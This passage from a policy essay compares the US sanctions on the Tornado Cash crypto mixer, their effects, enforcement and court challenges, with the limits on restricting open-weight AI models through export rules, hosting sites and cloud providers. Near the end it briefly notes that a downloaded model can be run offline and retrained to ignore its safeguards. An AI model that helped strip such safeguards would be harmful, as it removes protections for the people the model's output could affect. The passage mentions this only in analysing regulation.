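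These licences could also help stop developers from avoiding domestic measures by moving abroad. A compute tax or a national pause on data centres would push American developers to train in Norway or the Gulf, and they would need export licences to take their chips there. The US government could stop most of this movement by refusing the licences, since no other country has a comparable supply of chips. But it would have to refuse them to friendly countries that want the investment and to some of its own largest companies.

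## Software with no operator to press: Tornado Cash and open-weight models

An export licence gives officials leverage over a company that wants to ship something, but some software keeps working after its makers give up control of it, so there may be nobody left to license, fine or close. In August 2022 the US Treasury tried to stop people using one such program, the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

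### How Tornado Cash works

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can look up all its payments. Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, makes payments harder to trace by using smart contracts called pools. Each pool accepts one fixed amount, such as 1 ether or 100 ether.

1. The user's software invents a secret and sends the pool 1 ether, along with a scrambled version of the secret.
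2. The user waits while other people deposit 1 ether each.
3. The software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it knows one of the secrets without revealing which.
4. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ether to any address the user names, usually a new one.

If the pool holds 1,000 deposits, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from. But a new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it ether from the old address would link the two. Third parties called relayers therefore submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in return for a share of the withdrawal.

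The developers could change the pools at first. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, as Judge Don Willett recounts in the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Since then nobody has been able to alter, pause or delete the pools.

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury put the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its contracts on the US sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

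### How much use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity in Tornado Cash's ether pools before and after the sanctions, from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72 percent. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70.

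Other estimates of the drop in Tornado Cash's use range from 68 to 97 percent, but they cover different periods and count different things. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports a 68 percent fall in money entering the service over 30 days, while *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) reports a 97 percent fall in daily transactions on its main version. None of the estimates uses a comparison group, and the whole crypto market was already shrinking that year. But *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a sharp break in the same week on three separate blockchains, which is hard to explain without the sanctions.

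Some users moved to other privacy tools. Wu and Bear found that transactions across all such tools on Ethereum fell by 48 percent, much less than on Tornado Cash. Railgun, a rival to Tornado Cash, grew from 13 percent of these transactions in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025. Since May 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen coins, so a government that wants to separate criminals from ordinary users would probably welcome the shift.

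The people who left Tornado Cash after the sanctions seem to have been mostly law-abiding. Before the sanctions, about 14 percent of depositors had received their coins from a large exchange, which would usually know their names. Afterwards, under 3 percent had. Wu and Bear also cite research finding that attackers still used the mixer in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025, although they say the most sophisticated criminals had largely moved on to other methods by then.

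Researchers disagree about whether the remaining users had fewer deposits to hide among. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool, the most useful one for laundering large sums, held about 4,300 ether less. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months. In Wu and Bear's data, deposits exceeded withdrawals throughout the period, which supports Brownworth and colleagues' findings.

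### Who helped to enforce the sanctions

The Treasury could not switch off the pools, but several companies made them harder to use. The main websites went down, and firms that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked access. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the tokens in the listed addresses. Some exchanges refused coins that had passed through the mixer. Those refusals probably mattered most to ordinary users, who would have struggled to turn the coins into money.

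Skilled users could still reach the pools with a command-line program. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Each address deposited nearly 97 ether on average, so these were not casual users.

GitHub removed the mixer's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, then posted a copy for teaching and research. In September the Treasury confirmed that Americans could copy and discuss the code as long as they did not use the pools for prohibited transactions, and GitHub restored the code.

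Some of the companies that add transactions to the ledger also complied. Ethermine, a large mining pool, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions soon after the sanctions. Ethereum ended mining that September, and specialist firms called builders now assemble most blocks, or batches of transactions. Many builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions while its users challenged the sanctions in court. When a trial judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped.

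This barely obstructed the mixer. Among the large builders in the New York study, Titan Builder, with about a tenth of all blocks, handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who depended on Titan alone would wait about two minutes on average. Officials would have needed every builder to refuse in order to block the transactions.

Sanctions can also fail against a service with an operator. Money flowing into Garantex, a Russian crypto exchange, more than doubled after the Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, according to the same Chainalysis figures that Blockworks reported. Garantex's customers mostly had little to fear from American law. The exchange kept operating until March 2025, when police from the United States, Germany and Finland seized its websites and servers. They could not have done the same to the Tornado Cash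 pools.

### Why an appeals court rejected the sanctions

Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. The users lost at trial but won on appeal on 26 November 2024. The sanctions rested on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a pool because nobody can stop others from using it. The Treasury argued that the pools resembled contracts or services, but Willett replied that a contract needs a second party and a service needs human effort. He left it to Congress to update the statute.

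The ruling was narrow. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the ruling may not protect contracts that someone can still change, such as Tornado Cash's register of relayers. The judges also did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an organisation that the Treasury can sanction.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and told the trial court that the case was moot. It publicly cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The trial judge disagreed that the case was moot, and in April he barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions again.

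Use did not recover at once. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound in the weekly figures up to June 2025, although their abstract mentions a partial recovery. Later figures from blockchain data companies show a clearer return. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* estimates that Tornado Cash's share of all crypto mixing peaked near 59 percent before the sanctions, fell to about 16 percent and was back above 40 percent by late 2025. Bitquery finds that the mixer now holds more money than ever but has about a third fewer depositors. One thief can account for much of the traffic, as on 23 July, the mixer's busiest day of 2026, when a single hacker supplied $44 million of the $57 million deposited, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

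### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors also pursued Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the sanctions, and a Dutch court sentenced him in 2024 to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed.

Roman Storm, a co-founder who lives in Washington state, went on trial in New York in July 2025. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges, so prosecutors could retry them. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In February 2026 Wu and Bear still described the legal position as incomplete.

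The prosecution relied on much more than the code. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm and his partners paid for the infrastructure that kept the service running, promoted it and took more than $12 million in profit. It also says Storm knew more than $1 billion of criminal money had passed through the service. His defenders objected that the founders never controlled customers' coins, whereas money transmitters normally do.

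Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of this type over truly decentralised software whose makers never hold users' assets. A later administration could drop this policy. A developer who publishes a program and earns nothing from it has less to fear from the Storm verdict than one who runs a website and collects fees.

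### Strong models that anyone can download

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American open-weight alternative, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026). The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October.

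Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag for Chinese models is a reasonable guide, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The gap can still matter at any given time. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent. But restricting a closed model's abilities may only delay access to them until an open-weight model has them too.

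Italy's data protection authority ran into this limit in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order affected the company's own chatbot, but in the same week Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own data centres, and anyone could download it. Italians could therefore use the model without sending anything to DeepSeek. That was a good result if the authority wanted to protect personal data, but the order would have failed as a way to keep the model out of Italy.

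### The export category for closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations into a new export category, 4E091. Performing 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $175 million at $2.50 an hour. DeepSeek's V3 used about a twenty-fifth as many chip-hours.

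Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for certain companies in listed friendly countries if they stored the file securely. Officials would normally have refused licences for companies based elsewhere. The category also covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips. As Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, it exempted open weights, because export law generally does not restrict published technology. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one.

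Under this rule, a developer that sent its weights to one partner in Brazil could have needed a licence that officials would probably refuse, while a developer that posted the same file online for everyone needed none. Each stronger open-weight release would also have freed more closed models from control. This made some sense, because restricting a model does little good when people can download a better one. But it would have let the most permissive developer in the world set the limit for all the others.

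The category was never really tested, because the government abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying. The November 2026 rule on remote access deleted 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes, without adding another category for weights.

### Where officials could still apply pressure

Governments have the most influence over a developer before it releases a model, because one company then controls the only copies. Washington could make safety testing a condition of buying from Amazon, for instance, or ask it to delay publication while software firms fix the flaws that a new model can find. It has much less influence over Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, Ergo's users could have downloaded Kimi instead, so such American measures work best on abilities that no foreign open-weight model has yet.

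**Hosting sites.** Hugging Face can delete a model within minutes, and most people would not look much further. But a two-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Chinese models are also available from Alibaba's ModelScope. Copies of the image models that Civitai deleted stayed available elsewhere. Deletion could work against an obscure model that few people have saved, but would do little against a famous one.

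**Cloud providers.** Businesses usually rent a large model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. If Amazon and Microsoft dropped a model, many corporate customers would switch to another, much as exchange customers abandoned Tornado Cash. But a customer who rents only the servers can load any model, and the provider may not know which one.

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes and cost about $40 an hour to rent. Together they have about 250,000 TPP, roughly 2 percent of the threshold in the November rule. If they can serve 250 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 64,000 chips, at about $117 million a month, and its suppliers would notice. Limits on chips can therefore restrict a mass-market service but not a criminal group that needs one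 copy of the model, and smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

### A mixer needs a crowd

Tornado Cash cost its developers almost nothing to keep available, because the computers on the Ethereum network ran its pools and users paid a fee for each transaction. Whoever runs a public AI service has to pay for the chips. In this respect, large open-weight models are easier to restrict than Tornado Cash was.

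Open-weight models are harder to restrict than Tornado Cash when the target is a single determined user. A mixer hides each user among the others, so everyone who left Tornado Cash made it less useful to those who stayed. Cristodaro and colleagues compare the withdrawals to a bank run. An open-weight model works just as well if everyone else stops using it, so scaring off lawful users would not degrade a criminal's copy.

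Mixer users also had to use Ethereum for every deposit and withdrawal, and its ledger recorded each one for investigators to study. Somebody who has downloaded a model can run it offline and retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and no intermediary would have a record of what it is asked to do. But many crimes would still require the user to deal with companies that can check their customers, for example to buy laboratory materials or cash out stolen money.
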